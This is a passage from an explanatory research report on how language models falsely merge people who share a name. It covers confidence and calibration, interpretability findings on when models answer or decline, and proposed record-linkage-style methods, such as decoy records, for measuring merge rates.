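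None of these methods would detect that a document and the model's own memory came from the same source. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found across twelve models that a model accepts a wrong answer from outside more readily if it already tends to make that mistake. Part of this is reasonable, since anyone needs less evidence for something that already seems likely. But suppose a model learned a false claim from a web page during training, and a search later returns the same page. The page will seem to confirm the claim, and the model will have counted one source twice.

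## Why are merged answers stated with confidence?

Confidence in a merged answer can be high because there is good evidence for each fact, and the mistake is about which person the evidence describes. Experiments show that models give some wrong answers with high confidence, and that recognising a name makes a model less likely to decline a question. It is unknown how many of these confident errors are false merges.

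### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the link

Suppose a user asks when the geologist Ada Thornquist was born, and a model finds a page that gives a birth year for someone of that name. The answer could be wrong because the page has a misprint, or because the page is about the bookkeeper. Let λ be the probability that the page is about another woman. If it is about the right one, the answer is correct with probability *p*, and if it isn't, with probability *q*. The overall probability of a correct answer is

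$$(1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda q.$$

With *p* = 0.98, *q* = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the probability of a correct answer is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.88. (*q* is slightly above zero because the two women might share a birth year.) A system that ignores doubt about the link would report 0.98, which implies one error in 50 answers, but it would be wrong about one time in nine.

The excess confidence is λ(*p* − *q*), so it grows with the quality of the evidence for the fact. Even a perfect source, with *p* = 1, would leave the true probability at 0.90. More sources about the same woman can't raise it above 0.90 unless they also help identify her. The merge does no harm if *q* is as high as *p*, as when the user asks for something that is true of both women.

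The formula is ordinary probability theory, but applying it to language models is an inference, and nobody can look up a model's λ. A model might still learn to be less confident about common names, which would have the same effect as allowing for doubt about the link.

Average calibration figures could hide a model's overconfidence about people who share a name. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Suppose it answers 900 questions about people with unique names and gets 98% right, and 100 questions about people with shared names and gets 88% right. If it is always 97% confident, it is calibrated over the whole set, because 97% of the 1,000 answers are right, but it is overconfident by 9 percentage points on the questions about people with shared names.

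### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

A model can give a confident merged answer only if it answers at all. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines whether a model answers. They examined two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

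One feature was active almost only for known entities, and another almost only for unknown ones. The second was active for "Michael Joordan" and for a film called "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while asking the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly all of them, and removing that feature made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the "known" feature.

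Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Features that lead to a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declined to name a sport for an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

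The same mechanism can misfire without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Some of the "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The model seems to have recognised the name and answered, although it could not recall a paper.

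A famous namesake might set off the same process. Suppose someone asks about a dentist called Michael Jordan:

1. The name activates the "known" features, as it does for the basketball player.
2. Those features suppress the refusal that an unknown dentist would normally get.
3. The model recalls the facts it associates most strongly with the name, as in knowledge overshadowing, and attributes the player's birthplace to the dentist.

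This sequence is a hypothesis. Each step has some support, but no published study seems to have tested the steps together on namesakes. The word "dentist" might be enough to keep the "known" features inactive, since they can respond to differences as small as an extra letter in "Jordan". A researcher could test this by comparing the features' activity for the dentist with their activity for an equally obscure dentist who has a unique name, then suppressing the features to see whether the model declines to answer.

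*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a related failure involving two people who share only a first name. A prompt described Elon Ganor, but associations with technology entrepreneurs grew stronger through the model's layers until "Elon Musk" was the far more probable answer. This is one example of a famous name displacing a rarer one, and it doesn't show that a familiar name prevents a refusal.

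The evidence from Claude has limits too. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they present are ones where it worked. They also had to change the features by large amounts. Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so other mechanisms must be involved.

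Deciding to answer is also different from being confident in the answer. Ferrando and colleagues found that, among the questions a model had answered, a separate feature partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the probability that the feature ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

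### Why asking again may not expose a merge

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured confidence by comparing the meanings of repeated answers instead of their wording. Their method samples ten answers and uses a language model to check which of them imply each other. Answers that do so in both directions form a cluster, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of cluster *c*, the semantic entropy is

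$$-\sum_c P(c)\,\ln P(c).$$

In a simple version of the method, *P*(*c*) is the share of answers that fall in cluster *c*. Suppose five answers give Ada Thornquist's birth year as 1958, which is right for the geologist, and five give 1963, which is right for the bookkeeper. The entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, a clear sign of doubt. If nine of the ten answers agree, the entropy falls to 0.33, and if all ten agree, it is zero.

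The method should therefore detect a merge of conflicting facts such as these, but it would miss a merge that produces the same answer every time. If all ten answers include the claim that the geologist was convicted of fraud, the entropy is zero, and asking 100 times would not help.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are arbitrary errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude consistent errors that a model learned from false training data and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. A stable merge seems to be one of these excluded errors, so semantic entropy could miss it without contradicting their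 results.

The word "confabulation" can mislead here because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it in nearly the opposite sense, for errors that persist no matter how the model is run.

Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to biographies, using 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 people. For each claim, a model writes questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answers each question three more times. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but the new answers could repeat a merge. From the claim that the geologist was convicted in 2009, a model might produce the question "When was Ada Thornquist convicted of fraud?" Because the question doesn't mention that she is a geologist, every new answer would be 2009, which is correct for the bookkeeper, and the error would go undetected.

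### Confidence when the question is ambiguous

The most relevant calibration results from 2026 concern vague questions, not namesakes. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 clear questions, each with one right answer, and made an ambiguous version of each by replacing a specific reference with a vague one. The only correct response to an ambiguous version was to ask for clarification. They tested 16 confidence measures on five models, including GPT-4.1.

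They scored each measure by how well it identified the answers to withhold, where 1 is ideal and 0 is no better than chance. Adding the ambiguous questions lowered every score:

| Measure of confidence | Clear questions only | Clear and ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.61 | 0.42 |

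Questions with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name any desert animal, also lowered the scores. A model's answers to these questions vary even though any of them would be acceptable, so it appears too unsure, whereas with ambiguous questions it tends to settle on one interpretation and appear too sure.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that answers are a poor guide to ambiguity because they also depend on what the model has learned. For example, a model that has learned about only one Ada Thornquist would always give that woman's birth year, even if many other women share her name.

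Both results make it plausible that models are overconfident about shared names. The closest direct evidence is still Chen and Zhang's test with Mongol names, in which Qwen3-8B was confident in some of its false merges. No one has measured how confident newer models are without any mention of a possible second person.

### How many errors are confident ones?

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors about facts that a model knows. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, asked them again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the answers that became wrong. They separated confident answers from unconfident ones at the threshold that best distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

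Between 10% and 40% of the errors were above the confidence threshold, depending on the model, the questions and how confidence was measured. Training a model to follow instructions made it more confident in its errors. About a fifth of the basic Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Of three methods that used uncertainty to filter out errors, the one that measured how much repeated answers varied let the most errors through.

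These confident errors recurred across settings too often to be just noise. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that followed the child's request with those that followed a story about two students. For one Llama model, 27% of the questions with a confident error in either setting had one in both, compared with less than 4% expected by chance.

The study doesn't show how many of the errors were merges, because its questions were not about shared names. A merge in recall would fit its design, since the model can give the right fact when the prompt is different. The researchers left out cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer it has learned as true, which would exclude a merge in storage. The range of 10% to 40% is therefore a share of one kind of error, not of all errors.

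Long answers are harder to study because they mix true and false details. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called HalluEntity by dividing 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 short pieces of text, including names, dates and ordinary phrases. About 15% of the pieces were false. They tested whether 17 other models assigned lower probabilities to the false pieces than to the true ones.

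With Llama 3 8B, the plain probability of each piece had an AUROC of 0.57, little better than guessing. The best of five methods, which gives more weight to names and carries uncertainty forward from earlier words, reached 0.78. At its best setting, it found 66% of the false pieces, but 62% of the pieces it flagged were true. Larger models were rarely much better. In *Enoki* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.2 also scored 0.78 on this dataset when prompted to find the errors.

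Errors were most common at the ends of sentences, where 36% of the last six words were false, compared with 9% of the first six. Yet the models' raw probabilities showed more confidence towards the end. This could matter for merges because a sentence usually names its subject first and then adds details, which might belong to someone else.

HalluEntity can't settle the matter, however. The 17 models judged ChatGPT's text, so their scores don't show how confident ChatGPT was when writing it. The labels come from fact-by-fact checking and don't show whether a false detail was true of another person. Yeh and colleagues also could not test semantic entropy, because it scores whole answers rather than individual words.

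Readers may not be able to spot a false claim from the confidence a model states. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an average stated confidence of 0.92 for 83 true claims in biographies and 0.83 for five false ones. The false claims scored lower on average, but a reader who saw "83% confident" would probably still believe them. Five claims are too few for a reliable average.

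### Rare facts and rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains confident errors without referring to merges. Its explanation starts with arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from a pattern. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. A model that has learned to produce plausible birthdays will then produce false ones.

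They prove a lower limit on the error rate of a model that has learned only to predict text. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Suppose a calibrated model learns from 100 million examples about birthdays, 20% of which have a question that appears only once. Each question has 364 possible wrong answers, so the model will be wrong at least 18% of the time.

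Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't remove these errors because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests reward them for guessing and for leaving out any sign of doubt.

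Kalai and colleagues propose telling models to answer only if they are more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a wrong answer. A model that is exactly 90% sure would gain nothing on average by answering. This should discourage guesses, but it wouldn't stop a model that ignores doubt about the link. In the example of the birth year, the model would be 98% confident and expect to gain 0.98 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.8 points. But the true probability is 0.883, so it would lose about 0.17 points on average. It would answer when it shouldn't, despite following the instruction as well as it could.

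### Which account fits which errors?

Rare facts and guessing explain many errors well. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three other models each gave a different title for his dissertation. Nothing suggests that these details belonged to another Kalai. Guessing may also explain some apparent merges, because a model that guesses has to produce something plausible. Lindsey and colleagues interpret Claude's answer about Karpathy as a guess of this kind, although the answer credited him with other people's work.

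Rarity does not predict every kind of error. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) compared how often models invented a code for a medical concept with how common the concept was in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation was −0.04, so rarity accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. This is only weak evidence against Kalai and colleagues' account, because a concept that is common in hospital notes may have a code that rarely appears in a model's training text.

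Errors about facts that a model can recall are a better challenge. In the test in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that used pairs of scientists, the models also answered separate questions about the facts that decided each choice. In many cases, a model answered those questions correctly but still chose the wrong scientist. Missing knowledge can't explain these errors, though confusing two scientists in a forced choice is not the same as merging them.

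The theorem about rare facts also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each question has one right answer. Shared names violate the second assumption, since "When was Ada Thornquist born?" has two right answers, one for each woman with that name. A merge can occur even when both women's birth years appear hundreds of times and every sentence about them is true, so neither rarity nor false training data would explain it.

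Elsewhere in their theory, Kalai and colleagues do allow for such errors when a model can't represent a distinction. Their example is an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back, so it must be wrong at least half the time if both are equally common. A model that doesn't use the words distinguishing two namesakes would fail in the same way. Both sides therefore accept that merges can cause confident errors, but disagree about how many they cause.

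Some observations would favour one explanation over the other for a particular error:

| Observation | Guess about a rare fact | False merge |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, asked ten times | Answers usually vary | Answers may all agree |
| The wrong detail | Need not be true of anyone relevant | True of a particular other person |
| A clearer description of the person | Rarely helps, because the fact is missing | Often corrects the answer, if the merge is in recall |

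None of these is decisive alone. For instance, a model might always guess 1 January for an unknown birthday, and a merge in storage would remain even if the description were clearer.

An experiment could separate the effects of rarity and merges by training models on invented people. Half of the people would have a namesake, and within each half, some facts would appear once and others 100 times. If rarity is the main cause of errors, they should be concentrated among the facts that appear once, whether or not the person has a namesake. If merges matter, models should also make errors about facts that appear 100 times when the person has a namesake, and those errors should match the namesake's details. This would extend the overshadowing experiments of Zhang and colleagues to namesakes.

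The causes are harder to separate in data about real people. Someone with a famous namesake is often obscure, so both explanations predict errors about the same person. The most informative real cases would be pairs of namesakes who are both well documented.

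## How could a model's rate of false merges be measured?

No published study seems to have estimated how often a language model makes false merges in ordinary use. Researchers who link records estimate the same kind of error mainly by checking a sample of links by hand, counting links that cannot be right, adding invented records as decoys, or using the linkage program's own probabilities. Decoys look the most promising for language models. If a researcher invents a person with distinctive details, and those details turn up in an answer about someone else, they almost certainly came from the decoy.

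### Choosing what to count

Suppose a model writes four biographies of each of 50 people, with ten facts in each. In 20 of the 200 biographies, two of the ten facts belong to a namesake. The same errors give very different rates:

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with at least one merge | 20/200 | 10% |
| Facts that belong to someone else | 40/2,000 | 2% |
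| Pairs of facts that join two people | 320/9,000 | 3.6% |
| People with at least one merged biography | 5/50 to 20/50 | 10% to 40% |

For the third row, the ten facts in each biography form 45 pairs. A merged biography has two wrong facts and eight right ones, and pairing each wrong fact with each right one gives 16 wrong pairs. The last row depends on whether the 20 merged biographies are about the same few people or 20 different ones.

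The rate per pair of facts is the closest to the false-match rate in record linkage, because a biography implicitly links each of its facts to all the others. But a text with twice as many facts has about four times as many pairs, so a few long answers can dominate the result. Chiang and Lee use the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore, which is a share of facts. The rate per answer is probably the easiest for users to interpret, but it tends to rise as answers get longer. The examples below use the rate per answer.

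Refusals also affect the measured rate. If a model declines half the questions and makes a false merge in 5% of all its responses, including refusals, it makes one in 10% of the questions it answers.

### Checking a sample by hand

The simplest method is to pick some links at random and have people check them. Hu and colleagues did this for GPTKB 2.0 and found two errors in 100 links between identical names and nine in 100 between different names. Samples of this size leave a lot of uncertainty:

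| Errors found in 100 checks | True rates that fit the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | Up to about 3% |
| 2 | 0.6% to 7% |
| 9 | 5% to 16% |

Finding no false merges in 100 checks doesn't rule out a true rate of 2%. Even if the rate were 3%, a sample that size would still contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048. Measuring a rate of around 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 checks, and halving that margin takes four times as many.

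Researchers can check links more efficiently by concentrating on the ones they most want to know about. McVeigh, Spahn and Murray (2020) did this in *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking*, using voter registers from Alameda County, California. To find out how many voters changed party during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, they linked about 259,000 records from 1932 to about 288,000 from 1936 by name, address and occupation. They used both their own program and an established one called fastLink.

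McVeigh and colleagues then had someone check 800 of the links without knowing which program had made them. Of the fastLink links that the checker could judge, 45% were wrong. That is far higher than fastLink's overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included many links that only fastLink had made, most of which were false. After weighting each group by its real size, they estimated a false-match rate of 27% for fastLink (24% to 30%) and 11% for their own program (8% to 14%). They had an interest in the outcome, but had registered the design of the comparison in advance.

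Hand checking mainly assumes that the checker can tell whether linked records belong to the same person. In the California study, the checker could not judge 49 of the 800 links, and 45 of those joined people at different addresses. Counting all 49 as errors would raise the two rates to 29% and 14%. Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, also warn that reviewing links is expensive and doesn't always reveal the correct link.

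The problem is probably worse for language models, because a checker has to find both people to recognise a merge. If a model attributed the bookkeeper Ada Thornquist's conviction to the geologist of the same name, and there was little about the bookkeeper online, a checker might conclude that the model had invented the conviction. Hand checks would therefore undercount merges with obscure people.

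A second model could do the checking more cheaply, but it would make mistakes of its own. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) corrects for a detector's mistakes when it estimates how much of the text that models write in 30 languages is hallucinated. Applied to merged answers, its formula would be

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{answers flagged}}{\text{recall} \times \text{all answers}}.$$

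Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 answers, 60% of the flagged answers contain false merges, and the detector catches 75% of all answers that contain them. It has then caught 30 of these answers, and 30 divided by 0.75 is 40, so 4% of the answers contain false merges.

The correction can be far off if the detector's precision was measured on a test set with an unrealistic share of merges. Suppose a detector finds 75% of merges and wrongly flags 2% of answers without them. If half the answers in the test set contain merges, its precision is 97%. If only 1% of ordinary answers contain merges, its precision on those answers is 27%, so most of the answers it flags are false alarms. Using the 97% figure in the correction would then give an estimated merge rate of 3.5% instead of 1%.

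### Links that cannot be right

Doidge and Harron list several ways to estimate linkage errors without checking every link. One uses negative controls, which are records that should have no match. For example, if a hospital knows that 10,000 of its patients are alive, and a program links 50 of them to a register of deaths, all 50 links are false.

Suppose the program also links 2,500 of the 100,000 patients in a study to the register. If living patients in the study have the same 0.5% chance of a false link, about 490 of the 2,500 links are wrong, a false-match rate of about 20%. This assumes that the controls resemble the other living patients. But the controls may be known to be alive because they visited the hospital recently. The hospital then probably has their current address, and the program will make fewer mistakes about them.

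A researcher could ask a language model when living people with dead namesakes died. If the model gives the namesake's date of death, it has probably merged the two people. The researcher should also ask about living people with no known namesake, to estimate how often the model simply invents a date. This test is extrapolated from the method used on databases, and nobody seems to have tried it.

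As a different negative control, researchers have asked language models about things that do not exist. *HalluLens* (2025) reports how often models accept such questions and provide information. Every acceptance is an error, but the model may have made the information up rather than merged sources, so the acceptance rate isn't a merge rate. A low rate can also be misleading. Google's Gemma models gave no information about nonexistent medicines, but they also declined to answer questions about real ones.

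Another technique is to count implausible links, such as two overlapping hospital stays that a program attributes to one patient. Doidge and Harron call these links the "tip of the iceberg", because most false links look plausible. If an analyst can work out what share of false links would look implausible, they can estimate the total number of false links by dividing the count by that share.

In a biography, the equivalent might be an event dated after the subject's death. Suppose that combining the facts of two random namesakes would produce such an event a quarter of the time. If ten of 1,000 biographies contain one, the estimate is 40 merged biographies, or 4%. Real events after a death, such as the posthumous publication of a book, would have to be left out of the count.

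This estimate would probably be too low, because it assumes that a model is as likely to merge two people when their dates conflict as when they don't. A model that has learned that dead people don't take new jobs may avoid the conflicting combinations and still make the others. Doidge and Harron note a similar problem with databases, where people who link records often remove implausible links before analysts see the data. The mistaken biography of the swimmer Dick Hanley would pass the check, since nothing in it happens after 1970, the year it gives for his death.

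### Adding decoys

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel describe a more general method in *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*. They borrowed the idea from the study of proteins, where researchers add false sequences to a database to see how often their software matches them.

To estimate the false-match rate between two files, an analyst adds invented records to the larger file and runs the linkage program as usual. Since the decoys do not describe anyone, every link to a decoy is false. The estimate is

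$$\widehat{\text{false-match rate}} = \frac{\text{links to decoys} \times \dfrac{\text{real records in the larger file}}{\text{decoys}}}{\text{links between real records}}.$$

Suppose the larger file has 10,000 real records and an analyst adds 1,000 decoys. The program makes 2,400 links between real records and 12 links to decoys. There are ten times as many real records as decoys, so the analyst expects about 120 of the 2,400 links to be false, a false-match rate of 5%.

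The method has three requirements:

1. A decoy must never be a true match for a real record.
2. The decoys' names, birth years and other identifying details must follow the same distribution as those in the real file. Decoys with odd names would attract too few links.
3. The decoys must disturb the linkage as little as possible.

The third requirement limits how many decoys an analyst can add. Robach and colleagues found that estimates varied a lot when decoys made up less than 5% of the real file and stabilized at about 10%, the share they recommend. With more decoys, some programs accepted fewer matches. As the share rose to 20%, the actual false-match rate of one program, BRL, fell from 27% to 23%, but the share of true matches it found also fell, from 16% to 10%.

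Chance also affects the estimate. If the 12 decoy links in the example occurred independently, the same procedure could easily have produced anywhere from 6 to 21, which would put the false-match rate between about 3% and 9%. Robach and colleagues therefore advise repeating the procedure with new decoys and averaging the results.

### Relying on the program's own probabilities

Many linkage programs calculate a probability that each link is right, and these probabilities can be used to estimate how many links are wrong with no extra work. If 100 links have an average probability of 97%, about three of them should be wrong.

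Belin and Rubin proposed an early version of this approach in 1995. As Haque and Mengersen describe it, the method treats the match weights of all pairs as a mixture of two groups, true matches and non-matches. It transforms the weights, then fits a bell-shaped curve to each group. The part of the non-match curve above the threshold for accepting a link gives the expected number of false matches. The method works well when the two curves are far apart, but it needs good training data, made up of pairs already known to be matches or non-matches.

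Estimates based on a program's probabilities tend to be too low because the program's mistakes carry over into them. In the California study, McVeigh and colleagues accepted a link only if fastLink gave it at least a 90% probability of being correct. If those probabilities had been accurate, no more than 10% of the links would have been wrong, but the hand check indicated that 27% were.

One voter's records show part of the reason. William E. Brown was a carpenter living on Outlook Avenue in 1932, and the 1936 register has an identical entry. FastLink gave that pair a match probability of about 100%. It also gave about 100% to a William E. Brown who worked as a title examiner and lived on another street, and 97% to a musician called William Brown with no recorded address. At most one of these three 1936 entries could be the carpenter's. FastLink's final step kept the right link, but McVeigh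 and colleagues point out that if the carpenter had not registered in 1936, the program would have linked him to one of the other two men.

Correlated fields are another reason, since they make the Fellegi-Sunter weights too high.

The table compares both kinds of estimate with the truth in several tests. Rows 1, 2, 4 and 5 come from *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, and the others come from Robach and colleagues' paper on FlexRL.

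| Data and program | True false-match rate | Estimate from decoys | Estimate from the program's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian household survey, north, BRL | 7% | 17% | – |
| Italian household survey, north, fastLink | 79% | 75% | 20% |
| Italian household survey, one region, FlexRL | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| US survey of older people, fastLink | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| US survey of older people, FlexRL | 10% | 8% | 29% |
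| Simulated files, fedmatch | 51% | 8% | 10% |
| Simulated files, FlexRL allowing for changes over time | 18% | 37% | 20% |

In *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage*, the decoy estimates were off by about 15% of the true rate on average, while the estimates from probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. Most of the estimates from probabilities were too low, but FlexRL's estimate for the US survey was almost three times the true rate.

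Decoys can also fail badly, as they did on the simulated files. Robach and colleagues suggest that how fedmatch makes links may not suit the method. When the two estimates disagree, they advise trusting the one whose assumptions are more plausible. They also suggest comparing the program's own estimate with and without decoys. If it hardly changes, the decoys probably have not made the task much harder. In the Italian region, the program's estimate was 2% without decoys and 3% with them.

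For a language model, the equivalent of using the program's probabilities would be to average the model's confidence across many answers. This would estimate errors of every kind, not just false merges, and would miss many false merges if the model's confidence doesn't reflect doubt about the link.

### Experiments that come close to a decoy test

Several experiments on language models contain parts of a decoy test. The closest is *Where Knowledge Collides*, which gave 1,000 of its 2,000 invented people a second biography in the training text. The other 1,000 could serve as a control group. The study also invented many of the places, universities and companies, so a researcher could trace an answer to one of the two biographies. But like *Formality is Favored*, it treats the two biographies as conflicting knowledge, so its results don't measure the rate of false merges.

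Other studies of invented people deliberately avoid namesakes. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) uses 100,000 people and *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) uses 10,000, each with a unique full name. The second study drew its names from 400 first names and 1,000 surnames. If it had allowed repeats, about 125 pairs of people would have shared a full name by chance, enough for a small test of merging.

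Lee and colleagues used real people and places with shared names, so they could not change a name while keeping the rest of the page the same. *Beyond Similarity Search*, the study of questions about company filings, usefully lists in advance the wrong companies that a search by surname would return for each question, then checks the answer for them. It also includes a person with a unique surname as a control, but one control is too few to estimate a rate. Its falsehood label also covers answers that cite the wrong filing, so an answer with that label isn't necessarily a merge.

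### A decoy test for a language model

The missing experiment would add invented namesakes to a model's documents and compare the results with a control in which the same information appears under another name. The following design is an inference from the methods above, and nobody seems to have tried it on a language model:

1. Choose 1,000 real people and collect a few reliable pages about each.
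2. Write a page about an invented namesake for each person. The namesake should work in a similar field and have roughly as much written about them, but should have a different birth year, employer and award. The employer and award should be invented too, so that they are easy to recognise.
3. Ask the model about each real person three times, in separate conversations. The first time, include the invented namesake's page among the documents. The second time, include the same page with the name changed. The third time, replace it with an unrelated page.
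4. Count the answers that give the real person a detail from the invented page. An answer that mentions the namesake as a separate person doesn't count.

The results might look like this:

| Extra page in the model's input | Answers that give the real person an invented detail |
|---|---|
| The namesake's page | 60 of 1,000 |
| The same page under another name | 10 of 1,000 |
| An unrelated page | 2 of 1,000 |

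The two answers in the last row must be coincidences, such as a wrong birth year that happens to match. The first two rows differ by five percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Because only the name differs between those two versions, this would be good evidence that the shared name caused the merges.

About eight of the ten answers in the middle row would be merges of people with different names, as seems to have happened to James Keene. These belong in the total rate of false merges, but not in the part caused by shared names.

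Invented pages must meet the same requirements as decoy records. Each page should contain enough clues to show that it is about someone other than the real person. Otherwise, even a careful reader would merge the two, and the test would measure the quality of the page instead of the model. The pages should also look like real search results. A page that says "not to be confused with the geologist" would make the task too easy.

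The hardest requirement may be to add decoys with as little other effect on the model as possible. If a search tool supplies only five pages, the decoy should replace an irrelevant page, because replacing a useful one would leave the model with less information about the right person. Using one decoy per question is safer, because several in one input might make the model more careful, as large numbers of them did with BRL.

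An invented person can't be famous, so this version of the test can't show how often a famous namesake's details displace an obscure person's. A researcher could instead invent the obscure person and give that person a famous person's name. For example, the model might receive a page about an invented dentist called Michael Jordan and be asked where he grew up, which isn't on the page. If the model gives the basketball player's home town, it has merged the dentist with the player it learned about in training. The control would be the same page with an unusual name for the dentist.

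To test for merges in learned knowledge, researchers would have to put the invented people and their namesakes in the training text, with different names for the controls. Outsiders can't add text to a commercial model's original training data, so they would have to train small models or train existing models further. The results might not apply to the largest models.

It isn't clear whether invented people are a fair substitute for real ones. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) studied how models match names written in different scripts, and used 600 invented people as a control, with names built from parts of real Marathi names. With English prompts, the internal effect it studied was weaker for the invented people than for real ones. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compared invented and real names in factual recall questions,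 and found no consistent difference across languages or models. A decoy test should therefore include some real pairs of namesakes, to check whether models treat them like the invented pairs.

To estimate the rate in ordinary use, researchers would still have to scale the result by how often real searches return pages about namesakes, much as the formula for databases scales up the links to decoys. The 2024 tests of namesakes did not measure the rate in ordinary use either.

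The invented pages should contain only harmless details and stay off the public web, because otherwise the test could create the kind of false accusation it is meant to measure.

### Breaking down the results

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. In the California study, 46% of fastLink's links between records with different addresses were wrong, compared with 11% of links between records with the same address. The overall rate of 27% would have badly misled an analyst interested in people who had moved.

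Results can be divided by fame, because models recall facts about well-known subjects more reliably. Wikipedia page views are one measure of fame. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) provides another. It asked 36 models about each person and recorded the share that gave at least one specific, correct fact that could not be guessed from the question. A score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models recognised the person. Researchers should record the fame of both namesakes, since the difference in fame may matter more than the fame of either.

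Suppose a model makes false merges in 1% of answers about famous people and 10% of answers about obscure ones. Its overall rate would be 1.9% on a test in which 90% of the people are famous, but 5.5% on a test with equal numbers of famous and obscure people. With a separate rate for each group, readers could calculate the overall rate for the mix of questions they care about.

The rate also needs to be measured separately for each language, partly because names can become ambiguous when written in a different script. In Chen and Zhang's test with Mongol names, the five models correctly judged 88% to 100% of pairs from different languages when they had descriptions of both people, but their accuracy varied much more when they had only the names. If another model does the checking, its error rate may also differ by language. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* therefore estimates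 its detector's precision and recall separately for each language.

A third factor is how common the name is, and its effect is hard to predict. Common names cause more false matches in record linkage, but a language model might respond to a question about John Smith with a request for clarification, and answer one about Ada Thornquist as if only one person had that name. The rate of false merges could then be higher for rarer names, even though fewer people share them.

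These breakdowns require much larger samples. Three levels of fame, four languages and three levels of name frequency make 36 groups. Measuring a rate of about 2% to within one percentage point in every group would take around 27,000 answers. Most researchers could not check that many by hand, but software could search the answers for the invented details, and people could then read only the answers that contain them.

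Developers could publish such figures alongside their other test results. *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026) similarly recommends that developers of tools that look for research misconduct state which author database their tools use and how often it is expected to confuse people, as routinely as they report the tools' precision. If a database has merged two researchers, one of them can come under suspicion because of the other's papers.

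## How can a merge be caught or prevented in a single answer?

To catch a false merge, a checker has to determine both which person each source is about and whether the source supports the fact. Researchers have tested parts of this check on language models, but nobody seems to have tested the whole check. A system that doesn't join doubtful facts will also leave out some true ones.

### Checking an answer step by step

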